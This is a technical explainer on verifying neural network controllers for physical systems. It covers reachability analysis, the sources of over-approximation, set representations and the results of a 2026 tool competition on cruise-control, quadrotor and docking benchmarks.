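# Verified guarantees and observed robustness in neural network control systems

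## What does it mean to verify a neural controller, and what do tests show instead?

In a neural network control system, a neural network controls a physical system such as a car, an aircraft, a robot arm or a spacecraft. The physical system, or the equations that model it, is called the plant. The network takes in measurements of the plant's state, such as speed and position, and outputs a command, such as an acceleration or a torque. The command changes the state, the network receives the new state, and the cycle repeats in what is called a closed loop. Networks can learn control laws for plants that are hard to handle with classical design, but nobody can tell by reading a network's weights how it will behave in a new situation.

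Engineers can check a neural controller by formal verification or by testing. In formal verification, a program called a verifier uses the plant's equations and the network's weights to try to prove that no run of the modelled system can break a stated rule. In testing, people run the system, in simulation or on hardware, and record what happens. The two methods often give different results. A verifier may be unable to prove the safety of a controller that never fails in simulation, and a controller proved safe in the model may still crash.

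### A cruise controller

A small example makes the terms concrete. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the benchmarks of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. One of them is an adaptive cruise controller, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Each of the two cars obeys the same equations:

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad \dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2$$

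Here $x$ is position, $v$ speed, $a$ acceleration and $a_c$ the commanded acceleration. The last term is air drag. The factor 2 makes the real acceleration lag behind the command by about half a second.

The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 s), the following car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. Its output is the following car's commanded acceleration. The controller reads the state every 0.1 s and keeps its output constant in between (sample-and-hold), so it makes 50 decisions in 5 seconds.

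In the scenario, the lead car suddenly brakes with a command of −2 m/s² and loses roughly 9 m/s over those 5 seconds. Throughout, the distance between the cars must stay at or above $10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}$ metres, where $v_{\text{ego}}$ is the speed of the following car. At 30 m/s the minimum is 52 m, so the cars can violate the rule while still far from colliding. A rule like this, stated precisely enough to prove or refute, is called a specification. It has to hold for every starting state in the initial set. In this set, the lead car is between 90 and 110 m and travels at 32 to 32.2 m/s, while the follower is between 10 and 11 m and travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The gap therefore starts between 79 and 100 m.

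By checking only the network, a verifier can prove, for example, that the output always stays within certain limits. But whether a mild braking command is right depends on the state it leads to and the commands that follow. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural drug-delivery controller, such open-loop checks cannot establish that a control system stays safe over time.

### The guarantee as a formula

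Let $X_0$ be the initial set, $T$ the time horizon and $U$ the unsafe set, which in the example contains every state where the cars are too close. Let $W$ be the disturbance set: the range of unmodelled influences, such as gusts or sensor errors, against which the proof has to hold. Write $\xi(t; x_0, w)$ for the state that the modelled closed loop reaches at time $t$ from the start $x_0$ under the disturbance $w$. The guarantee is then

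$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall w \in W,\ \forall t \in [0,T]: \quad \xi(t; x_0, w) \notin U.$$

What a proof guarantees depends on the choice of $X_0$, $W$ and $T$. The cruise benchmark has no disturbance, since the lead car's command is exactly −2 throughout. If the lead car brakes harder, the proof no longer applies. Another benchmark in the same competition, a simple wheeled vehicle, adds an error of up to 0.0001 in either direction to the acceleration. Some specifications also require progress. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) pairs the avoid property with a reach property, which requires every starting state to lead into a goal set at some step before the horizon.

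The reachable set $R(t)$ contains every state the model can be in at time $t$, from any start in $X_0$ and under any disturbance in $W$. The guarantee holds exactly when $R(t)$ and $U$ have no state in common at any time up to $T$. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* that $R(t)$ cannot be computed exactly for most systems. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation $\hat R(t)$, a set that contains $R(t)$ and may be larger. The paper's algorithm first bounds the network's outputs over all states in the initial set, then bounds the plant's motion over one sampling interval under all of those outputs. It repeats these steps from the set reached at the end of each interval.

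If $\hat R(t)$ contains no unsafe state, this proves safety, because $R(t)$ lies inside $\hat R(t)$. If $\hat R(t)$ does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because they may be states that no run of the model enters. For example, suppose the closest any run comes to breaking the distance rule is 5 m, and the computed set is 8 m too wide on that side. The tool then finds states that break the rule by 3 m, although no run can reach them.

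A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false of the model. A tool that always returns "unknown" is sound, so users also want a verifier that reaches a verdict. The software presented in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) returns a status of verified, falsified or unknown. An unknown, or inconclusive, result means that the tool has neither proved the property nor found a violation.

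How a tool reaches these answers depends on its method. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a verifier that can compute the exact reachable set when the plant is linear and the network is piecewise linear. It then returns "safe" or "unsafe", and if the result is "unsafe", it can list all the starting states that lead to a violation. With an over-approximation, it can only return "safe" or "uncertain". If the result is "uncertain", it simulates the system from 1,000 random inputs and reports "unsafe" if any run breaks the rule. Otherwise, the result stays unknown.

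All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the cruise controller safe in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds, though the fastest, immrax, analysed a version in which the network acts continuously instead of every 0.1 s. Akinwande and colleagues converted the same benchmark to discrete time steps and ran six tools on it. Five proved the controller safe, so the inconclusive result from the sixth, CROWN-Reach, reflects a problem with the tool rather than the car. The "inconclusive" label covers software errors as well as imprecision.

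These proofs cover 5 seconds, and a controller can be safe for that long without being safe indefinitely. Tools that push sets forward through time accumulate error at every step, which confines them to finite horizons. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) combines a single logical analysis of the plant with checks of the network, so it can prove or refute safety for unlimited time. Applied to cruise controllers, the method found whole regions of starting states with counterexamples in the larger of two networks. Two rounds of the procedure produced a network that was safe except at very small distances.

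### What a set of test runs establishes

A test picks one starting state and one disturbance and follows the run that results. It helps to score each run by its smallest margin. For the cruise controller this is

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 5} \bigl( D_{\text{rel}}(t) - D_{\text{safe}}(t) \bigr),$$

the least amount by which the actual distance exceeded the required one. A negative score means a violation. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe a general version of this score for specifications in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time.

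Empirical robustness is how often, or under how large a disturbance, a controller meets its specification in the runs tested. People report it as a success rate over sampled runs or as the worst run found by a deliberate search. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure under a probability model of the disturbances, and estimating the probability of failure, which is the number that matters for certification.

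A success rate supports a statement about probability. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) sample enough scenarios that, if none produces a violation, they can state with confidence at least $1-\delta$ that the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$. If the true failure probability exceeded $\varepsilon$, $N$ independent runs would all succeed with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. After 1,000 independent runs without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.3%.

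That bound applies to the distribution from which the tester drew the runs. Suppose every start in one corner of the initial set leads to a violation, and the corner makes up a thousandth of the set. A thousand uniform draws will all miss it about 37% of the time. If the car often starts in that corner on the road, the success rate from testing greatly overstates how often it will avoid a violation.

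Testing supports a weaker claim than verification, but it can cover a larger operating region. Curcio and colleagues obtained operating regions for their neural controllers that were 6.14 times as large as a mathematically certified region on a cart-pole (a pole balancing on a moving cart) and 224 times as large on a simulated quadrotor drone. The certified regions were for different, control-theoretic controllers, so these ratios reflect differences in controller quality as well as in the strength of the guarantee.

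A search, by contrast, looks for one $x_0$, one $w$ and one $t$ that put the state in $U$, and a single such example disproves the guarantee. In the competition's airplane benchmark, JuliaReach started from the highest value in every coordinate and found a violation within seven control periods. If a search finds nothing, however long it runs, the guarantee remains unproved. A violation found in simulation also needs checking, because a simulator approximates the solution of the equations. CORA, another of the competing tools, recomputes any violating run with reachability analysis before it reports a falsification.

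Tests are useful alongside a proof, even though they cover only some of the runs that the proof covers. Xiang and colleagues plotted 100 random runs of a cruise controller inside the reachable set they had computed for it. The runs show states that the model does reach, and the computed set contains every state it can reach, so the boundary of the true reachable set lies somewhere between the runs and the edge of the computed set.

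### Reading a verdict together with a test result

Much depends on whether the tests ran on the verified model or on a real machine.

| Verdict on the model | Tests show no failure | Tests show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Agreement. If the tests ran on the machine, they are also some evidence that the model fits it. | Impossible on the same model under the same conditions, unless the software has a bug. Otherwise the run fell outside the initial set, horizon or disturbance set, or the machine differs from the model. |
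| Inconclusive | The controller is safe and the computed set is too large, or a violation exists that no test hit. | On the model, the failure settles the question: the controller violates its specification. On the machine, the question about the model stays open. |
| Violated | The bad run is rare, or the tester's sampling avoided it, or the machine is more forgiving than the model. | Agreement, though the two failures may have different causes. |

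An inconclusive verdict is hardest to interpret when tests find no violation. JuliaReach had this result twice in the 2026 competition, for a quadrotor and for a spacecraft docking with another. Simulations indicated that both controllers were correct, but JuliaReach was too imprecise to prove it except for a smaller initial set. The quadrotor controller does meet its specification, since CORA found a proof in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach found one in just under an hour. Whether the docking controller is safe remains unknown, because no tool has found a proof or a violation.

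A proof followed by a failure causes more alarm, and it has happened on a real car, as a later section recounts.

### Two separate disagreements

The table mixes two problems, conservatism and model mismatch. Conservatism is the amount by which the computed set exceeds the model's true reachable set. It comes from the simplifications that tools make when they bound the network and the plant, and it can prevent a verifier from proving that a safe controller is safe. Model mismatch is any difference between the verified system and the one that runs, whether in dynamics, sensing, timing or arithmetic. Because of it, a controller can fail even when its proof is valid.

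Tran and colleagues encountered model mismatch in their own cruise controller. They made the lead car brake harder than in the competition, at −5 m/s², and started the cars with only 6 to 10 m to spare. They used NNV to prove the controller safe on the linear, drag-free model it was trained on, provided the lead car started at 27 m/s or more. When they added drag, the same network became unsafe at every starting speed they tried, from 24 to 30 m/s. They called this surprising, and it is, because drag at 30 m/s reduces a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s². However, the second model also ran in continuous time, while the first used steps of 0.1 s, so drag may not account for the whole change.

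The proofs on the linear model were correct. A more precise verifier would have confirmed them, because the model's exact reachable set also stays clear of the unsafe set. Removing conservatism therefore does not fix a mismatch between the model and the machine. Conservatism can also be a problem when there is no mismatch. In the docking benchmark, the equations are the whole system, but the tools still cannot determine whether the property holds.

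Accounting for model error can make over-approximation worse. Manganaris and colleagues regard dependence on highly accurate, deterministic models as a fundamental limit of methods that propagate sets. One remedy is to measure the model's error and add it to the disturbance set. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) bounds the difference between a mathematical model and a high-fidelity simulator with a function $\gamma(x,u)$ of the state $x$ and command $u$. But a larger disturbance set makes the reachable set larger, and usually makes the over-approximation looser too, so a proof that succeeded on the idealised model can become inconclusive.

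## Why is the computed reachable set larger than the true one?

A verifier stores the states it is tracking as a shape, such as a box, and at each step computes a new shape that contains every successor. A sound verifier may include unreachable states in this shape but may never leave out a reachable one, so errors in different steps cannot cancel out. If each control step made the shape 10% too large, the error would compound to a factor of 117 over the 50 steps of the cruise benchmark.

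The computed reachable set is larger than the true one for five main reasons: the network's activation functions, the link between state and control, the shape of the stored set, the plant's nonlinear equations, and switches between modes.

### Activation functions

Many controllers use the activation function ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. To bound a whole network, a verifier encloses this bent function between two straight lines, because lines are easy to carry through the multiplications and additions of the next layer. Li and colleagues give the usual choice for an input $z$ between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$:

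$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

On $[-1, 1]$ the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. At $z = 0$ it equals 0.5, while the neuron's true output is 0. This gap is relaxation error, and it arises only when the input range contains zero in its interior. If the tool splits the range at zero, the error disappears because the function is a straight line on each piece, constant on $[-1, 0]$ and equal to $z$ on $[0, 1]$.

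On a symmetric range $[-w, w]$, the gap at zero is $w/2$, so anything else that widens the computed set also makes the relaxation worse. Smooth activations such as tanh need tangent and secant lines, and cutting the range reduces their error but doesn't remove it.

### The link between state and control

Take a plant with one state variable and a controller that always pushes back with half the state:

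$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -0.5\,x_t, \qquad x_0 \in [-1, 1].$$

The state halves at every step, so the true set after one step is $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Suppose a tool correctly bounds the controller's output as $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and then adds this interval to the state's interval, $[-1, 1]$. The result is $[-1.5, 1.5]$. Reaching 1.5 would require the controller to output 0.5 when the state is 1, but it outputs 0.5 only when the state is −1.

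| Step | True half-width | Half-width with the terms bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 57.7 |

In this example, the dependency problem makes the computed set grow exponentially while the true set shrinks to a point. The bounds on the network are already exact, so improving the network verifier would not help.

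The problem arises when engineers connect a good tool for networks to a good tool for differential equations. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) explains that the two tools usually describe sets in different ways, and each conversion between the two descriptions loses some of the dependence.

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, measured the effect on an oscillator stabilised by a rotating mass. The controller had 300 neurons, and the initial set was only 0.01 wide in each of the four state variables. The analysis failed after 2 control steps when the network tool passed only the network's output range to the plant tool, but ran past 20 steps when it passed a formula linking output to state.

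### The shape of the stored set

For example, a plant with two state variables and no controller might rotate the state by 45 degrees about the origin at every step. The initial set is the square with $x_1$ and $x_2$ both in $[-1, 1]$. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has a half-width of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.414$. The tool stores that box, rotates it by another 45 degrees and encloses the result in a new box of half-width 2. The half-width grows by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ at each step, so after 20 steps it is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The true reachable set at that point is the original square, which has made two and a half turns.

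Enclosing a rotating set in a new box at each step makes the computed set larger, which is called the wrapping effect. It happens because a box keeps the range of each coordinate but loses the relation between them. Shorter steps make it worse: a full turn enlarges the box 16-fold in 8 steps of 45 degrees, and about 480-fold in 360 steps of one degree. The reachable sets of vehicle models rotate as the heading changes. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that this is why their tool CLIPPER, which reports boxes, is less precise than CORA on some vehicle benchmarks.

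Several groups, including Schilling and colleagues, use "wrapping" broadly for all error that accumulates over the control steps, including error from losing the link between state and control. Separating this error from the error caused by the shape of the state set helps in choosing a remedy, because a better shape does not help if the tool still treats the control as independent of the state.

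### Nonlinear equations

Most plants have nonlinear equations. The oscillator of Dutta and colleagues, for example, contains the term $0.1 \sin(x_3)$, and a tool that works with polynomials has to replace the sine with a polynomial and an error bound. Near zero the simplest choice is $\sin x \approx x$, which is wrong by at most $w^3/6$ on $[-w, w]$. This bound is 0.00017 for $w = 0.1$, or 0.17% of the half-width, and 0.17 for $w = 1$, or 17%. A set ten times as wide therefore produces an error a thousand times as large, and the tool adds this error to the set before the next step.

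Linear bounds on products also enlarge the computed set. For example, when $x$ and $y$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$, each of the two standard linear upper bounds on $xy$ equals 1 at $x = y = 0$, where the product is 0.

A polynomial of higher degree usually reduces the error, but not always. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, examined the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 that is common in neural controllers. They approximated it on $[-4, 4]$ by Taylor polynomials, which match the function at the centre of the interval, and by Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the interval as a whole. The largest errors were:

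| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.000000000058 |

The Taylor errors grow because a Taylor series converges only as far as the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For the sigmoid that distance is $\pi$ (about 3.14), but the interval extends to 4. Making the sigmoid steeper, so that it acts more like a switch, shrinks the distance in proportion. The distance is shortest when the set is centred on the switching point.

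The change of polynomial made it possible to prove safety for two closed loops that had stayed safe in 50,000 simulated runs but had given an inconclusive result before. The overall gain was modest, though. At degree 4, the largest provable initial set was 7 to 22% wider on the pendulum and two damped oscillators, and at most 67% wider on loops with neural controllers. There was no gain for plants with purely polynomial equations. Xie and Alanwar attribute the remaining limit to how both versions store sets.

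### Switches between modes

Some systems switch between modes that each have their own equations. Suppose a robot approaches a post that stands at sideways position $y = 0$. The robot starts with $y$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$ and moves 1 m left if $y < 0$ and 1 m right otherwise, so it ends in $[-1.1, -1]$ or $[1, 1.1]$. A tool that stores a single interval has to use $[-1.1, 1.1]$, which is 11 times as long as the two true pieces combined and includes the post's position.

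The tool can avoid this excess by keeping two sets, but this doubles the computation, and each set may divide again at the next switch. ReLU networks have this problem because every pattern of active and inactive neurons is a mode in which the network is linear. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) divide a set in two at each neuron whose input can have either sign. With 10 such neurons, one set can become 1,024 in one control step and more than a million in two, although many combinations are usually empty. To limit the number, their tool can merge the pieces after each step into their convex hull, the smallest set without dents or gaps that contains them, but this brings back some of the excess.

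### Representations that preserve dependence

Intervals record the ranges of $x$ and $u$ but not how the two are related. A Taylor model keeps the relation by writing each quantity as a polynomial in shared variables, plus an interval (the remainder) that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. In the halving example, let $a$ in $[-1, 1]$ stand for the starting state. Then $x = a$ and $u = -0.5a$, so the next state is $0.5a$. After ten steps the Taylor model is $0.5^{10}a \approx 0.00098a$, which gives the exact reachable set.

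Dutta and colleagues approximate the neural network with a new polynomial at each control step, which they fit by regression to samples of the network on the current set. They then approximate this polynomial with a piecewise linear function, within a known tolerance, and use an optimiser to bound the difference between that function and the network. The tolerance and this bound together give the remainder. The polynomial and the remainder form a Taylor model of the network that the plant tool can process directly.

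Taylor models reduce the loss of dependence, the wrapping and the error from nonlinear equations, but the remainder is still an ordinary interval. In the halving example, an error of ±0.001 in the state produces an error of ±0.0005 in the control. If the tool treats these errors as unrelated, it adds them to get ±0.0015, and after ten steps the remainder reaches ±0.058. Taylor models therefore only delay the rapid growth in error, and they work well as long as the remainder stays small.

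They also require a lot of computation in high dimensions. A full polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables has 1,820 terms, and one of degree 10 has 646,646.

Zonotopes are simpler and cheaper. A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, called generators, each of which can contribute with a weight between −1 and 1:

$$\Bigl\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \zeta_i\, g_i \;:\; -1 \le \zeta_i \le 1 \,\Bigr\}.$$

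The tool rotates a zonotope by rotating its centre and generators, so the square from the wrapping example keeps its exact size for any number of steps. More generally, the tool can pass zonotopes through linear equations and the linear parts of a network without error.

Nonlinear functions still cause error. In an example from Schilling and colleagues, a state variable equals $0.6a_1^2 - 0.5a_1 + 0.4a_2 + 1.7$, with $a_1$ and $a_2$ in $[-1, 1]$. The zonotope keeps the two linear terms but replaces $0.6a_1^2$ with the interval $[0, 0.6]$, as if it were independent of $a_1$. Relaxation errors also add generators, and when there are too many, the tool has to merge some into a box, which causes wrapping again.

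Schilling and colleagues use zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. Their method keeps the plant's polynomial from one control cycle to the next and updates only the part that describes the control inputs, so conversions between the two representations preserve most of the dependence.

Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the weights. They can describe curved sets, such as the arc of points $(a, a^2)$, and polynomial equations can be applied to them without error. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval, so a sigmoid still requires an approximation. The number of terms grows with every multiplication, so the tool has to simplify the set regularly.

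Tran and colleagues' 2019 paper uses star sets, which add linear constraints on the weights of their basis vectors. The state and control sets share weights, so the method combines each piece of the control set only with the states that produce it. For a ReLU network and a linear plant with discrete time steps, the computed reachable set then equals the true one, but the number of sets grows. The method proved an emergency braking system safe, which an older method using polyhedra without shared weights had failed to do.

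### Linear bounds across time steps

Another way to preserve dependence is to treat the whole run as one function. A loop with 50 control steps becomes a chain of 50 copies of the network and the plant, whose only inputs are the initial state and the disturbances. The tool starts from the quantity of interest, such as the distance between two cars at step 50, and works backwards. It replaces each nonlinear operation with its upper or lower linear bound, depending on the sign of the coefficient in front of it, until the expression contains only the initial state and the disturbances. In the halving example, the bound on $x_{10}$ is $0.00098\,x_0$.

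Li and colleagues estimate that one such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, which is routinely computed when training networks. Akinwande and colleagues call this approach symbolic reachability, and contrast it with concrete reachability, in which the tool puts a box around the set at every step. Symbolic bounds greatly reduce both the loss of dependence and the wrapping.

They do not remove relaxation error, and they need a range for each neuron's input before the tool can choose the lines. CLIPPER takes these ranges from a preliminary box calculation, so loose boxes lead to loose lines. Suppose a ReLU at step 10 of the halving example received the state as its input. The box would give the range ±57.7, and the ReLU's upper line would be 29 too high at zero. On the true range, the line would be only 0.0005 too high. The tool can instead compute each range with a separate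 backward pass, which gives tighter lines, but the total work then grows roughly with the square of the number of time steps.

Linear bounds can also be used in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval and is the form that the plant tool needs. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) does this by requiring the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. For a ReLU on $[-1, 1]$, the lines can be $z/2$ and $z/2 + 0.5$, so the output is $z/2$ plus a number between 0 and 0.5.

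### Splitting and branch and bound

Most of these errors shrink with the set, so a tool can reduce them by splitting the initial set into pieces, analysing each one and taking the union of the results. Schilling and colleagues needed this for a wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal region within 10 seconds. In a single run, the computed set extended slightly beyond the goal region in one of the four state variables. They split one variable into 3 parts and another into 8, and proved the property with 24 runs of about 4 seconds each. The runs are independent, so a computer can do them in parallel.

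Splitting the initial set works poorly against errors that grow exponentially. In the halving example with intervals, cutting the set into $k$ pieces reduces the half-width after ten steps from 57.7 to about $57.7/k$. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 5,800 pieces for a single state variable. With $n$ variables cut into $k$ parts each, the number of pieces is $k^n$. Ten parts per variable make 10,000 pieces for four variables and a trillion for twelve.

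Branch and bound spends this effort selectively. The tool first computes a bound for the whole set. If that bound does not prove the property, the tool divides the set, discards every piece whose bound suffices and divides the others again. It also looks for violations, and stops when no pieces remain, when it finds a violation or when it runs out of time.

The choice of cut matters a great deal. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies the set's width in each variable by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound, then cuts along the variable with the largest product. The tool can also split on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases, which removes that neuron's relaxation error in both.

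In a closed loop, the tool can also cut at a later time step. Pieces of the initial set may have grown wide again by step 30, so a cut then can reduce errors that an early cut hardly affects. With the same number of pieces, CLIPPER's final sets were 1.4 to 1.7 times as tight when it could make later cuts as when it could cut only the initial set, though allowing later cuts took somewhat longer. Better bounds also reduce the number of cuts needed. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), bounds that accounted for the network's curvature led to substantially fewer branches on a small tanh controller with six inputs, though each bound takes more computation.

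Some methods avoid propagating sets altogether. The tool DeepNNC, which Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) present in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, runs simulations from selected starting states and uses a Lipschitz constant $K$, a limit on how fast the final state can change as the start changes. If $\varphi(a)$ and $\varphi(b)$ are the final states from two starts $a < b$, then every start between them leads to a final state of at least

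$$\frac{\varphi(a) + \varphi(b)}{2} - K\,\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

In the halving example, $K = 0.00098$, and two simulations from −1 and 1 give the exact lower limit. No error accumulates from step to step. But the bound depends on $K$, and the constant in the paper's general proof grows exponentially with time. The tool therefore uses local estimates, and an estimate that is too low would invalidate the guarantee. With several state variables, the tool also nests one search inside another, so the number of simulations can multiply with each added variable.

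### Limits in principle

No future tool will eliminate the excess for every system. Schilling and colleagues note that reachability is undecidable for nonlinear dynamical systems, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether a given state is reachable. The same limit applies to hybrid systems in general, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, because a nonlinear dynamical system is a hybrid system with one mode. Undecidability does not rule out a proof for a particular controller.

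Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete even without a plant, a result Zhang and colleagues attribute to Katz and others in 2017. A proposed violation is quick to check, but no known method can always find one, or rule it out, in time polynomial in the size of the network. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The cruise controller has 100 neurons. If all of them were ReLUs, they would have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, conceivable activation patterns, and the controller makes its decision 50 times. Practical tools depend on most neurons having inputs of constant sign over the set in question, which becomes less likely as the initial set grows.

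### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the unsafe set and works backwards in time. Let $g(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. For a fixed controller, the method computes the value function

$$V(x,t) = \min_{w}\ \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} g\bigl(\xi(\tau)\bigr),$$

where $\xi$ is the run that starts from $x$ at time $t$ under the disturbance $w$. $V$ is the smallest margin that the worst disturbance can bring about before the horizon $T$. The states with $V(x,0) \le 0$ form the backward reachable tube, which contains every start from which some disturbance leads to a violation. The controller is safe if no state of the initial set lies in the tube.

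To find $V$, a program puts a grid over the state space and solves a differential equation backwards from time $T$, where $V = g$. At each grid point, it chooses the disturbance that lowers the margin most. It doesn't fit a box or a zonotope around a moving set, so there is no wrapping, and the tube can have any shape. If the controller receives the exact state, the program evaluates the network at each grid point, so there is no relaxation error or loss of dependence. The result also includes the worst disturbance, which is a counterexample when the controller is unsafe.

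In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply the method to controllers that receive inexact state estimates, such as one that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. They add the estimation error to the disturbance. For simple controllers, they can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, they use a network verifier to compute a box that contains every command the controller might give at a state. The analysis then becomes conservative again, to the extent that the box is larger than the true set of commands.

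The main drawback is the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, the aircraft's three state variables require a million points, the six variables in the cruise benchmark require a trillion, and a 12-variable aircraft model requires $10^{24}$. A finite grid also gives only an approximate value function, so a strict proof has to account for the numerical error.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute backward sets without such a grid and combine them with forward sets. A tool that computes backward sets has to distinguish states that may reach a target set, under at least one disturbance, from states that must reach it under all disturbances. To prove that a system avoids danger, the tool needs a set that contains every state that may reach the unsafe set, so an error is safe if it enlarges the computed set.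 To prove that the system reaches its goal, the tool needs a set that contains only states that must reach the goal, so an error is safe if it shrinks the computed set.

### When the set is exact and still looks too large

A computed set can be much wider than any test run without any excess at all. Consider a position that drifts under a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t, \qquad -0.1 \le w_t \le 0.1, \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

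After 100 steps the exact reachable set is $[-10, 10]$. It contains no unreachable state, so splitting it or storing it in a better form would not change it. If the disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed, the final position has a standard deviation of about 0.58. Nearly all runs end within 2 of the origin, and fewer than one in 100,000 ends more than 5 away. A tester who plotted a thousand runs inside the computed set would probably conclude, wrongly, that the verifier was imprecise.

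This is worst-case pessimism, which differs from conservatism as defined earlier because the true reachable set is itself this large. Some authors use one word for both. A user can reduce the pessimism by assuming a smaller disturbance set or accepting a probabilistic statement, but either change weakens the guarantee. Enlarging the disturbance set to cover the disturbances that really occur, which a later section discusses, increases the pessimism and strengthens the guarantee.

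Whether the pessimism is excessive depends on the physical system. A steady crosswind or a miscalibrated sensor pushes in the same direction at every step, so the position does reach 10. The estimate of one in 100,000 was calculated for independent disturbances, but the proof is valid without independence.

An engineer can find out which problem is present by searching the model for a disturbance that drives the state to the edge of the computed set. In the drift example, a constant disturbance of 0.1 reaches the edge, so no calculation can give a tighter bound. In the halving example, no run comes close to 57.7. A failed search is weaker evidence, because it may have missed a run that reaches the edge.

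## How conservative are current tools in practice?

The yearly competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe is useful for assessing conservatism because every tool runs on the same hardware and starts from the same problems. The four tools in the 2026 competition were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The 12 benchmarks contain 23 separate questions, eight of which are variants of one aircraft collision-avoidance problem. The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

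Between them, the tools settled 21 of the 23 questions, with 14 proofs and 7 violations. The two left open are spacecraft docking and CartPole. The organisers reused the benchmarks from 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, took 14 minutes on a double pendulum, down from 40 the year before.

CROWN-Reach settled all 21 by itself, and CORA settled 20. On these five problems at least one tool failed to find a proof for the full initial set:

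| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved in 1,024 pieces, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 6 s | proved in 225 pieces, 67 s | proved in 72 pieces, 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved by repeated splitting, 412 s | proved in 640 pieces, 135 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | no result | unknown |
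| CartPole | proved only for a smaller initial set, 227 s | unknown, 6 s | no result |

### Docking, quadrotor and CartPole

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that tightens as it nears its target:

$$\text{speed} \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054 \times \text{distance}.$$

The controller makes one decision per second for 40 seconds. Simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set that CORA computes explodes over time. The network's 512 tanh neurons and the loss of the dependency between state and control during the analysis are more likely causes than the plant, whose equations are linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to its nonlinear speed limit, but that limit does not affect how the set grows.

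The speed limit does cause a separate problem. Along each axis, the spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 m away, with a velocity of up to 0.28 m/s in either direction. The nearest and fastest start is therefore 99 m away at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s. That leaves a margin of 0.007 m/s before the controller acts, so even a slight overestimate of the speed makes the result inconclusive.

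JuliaReach found a proof in 7 seconds after its developers halved the range of initial velocities. This change lowered the fastest starting speed to 0.198 m/s and raised the smallest initial margin to 0.205 m/s, 28 times the margin for the full range. The tool then had fewer states to follow and far more room for error.

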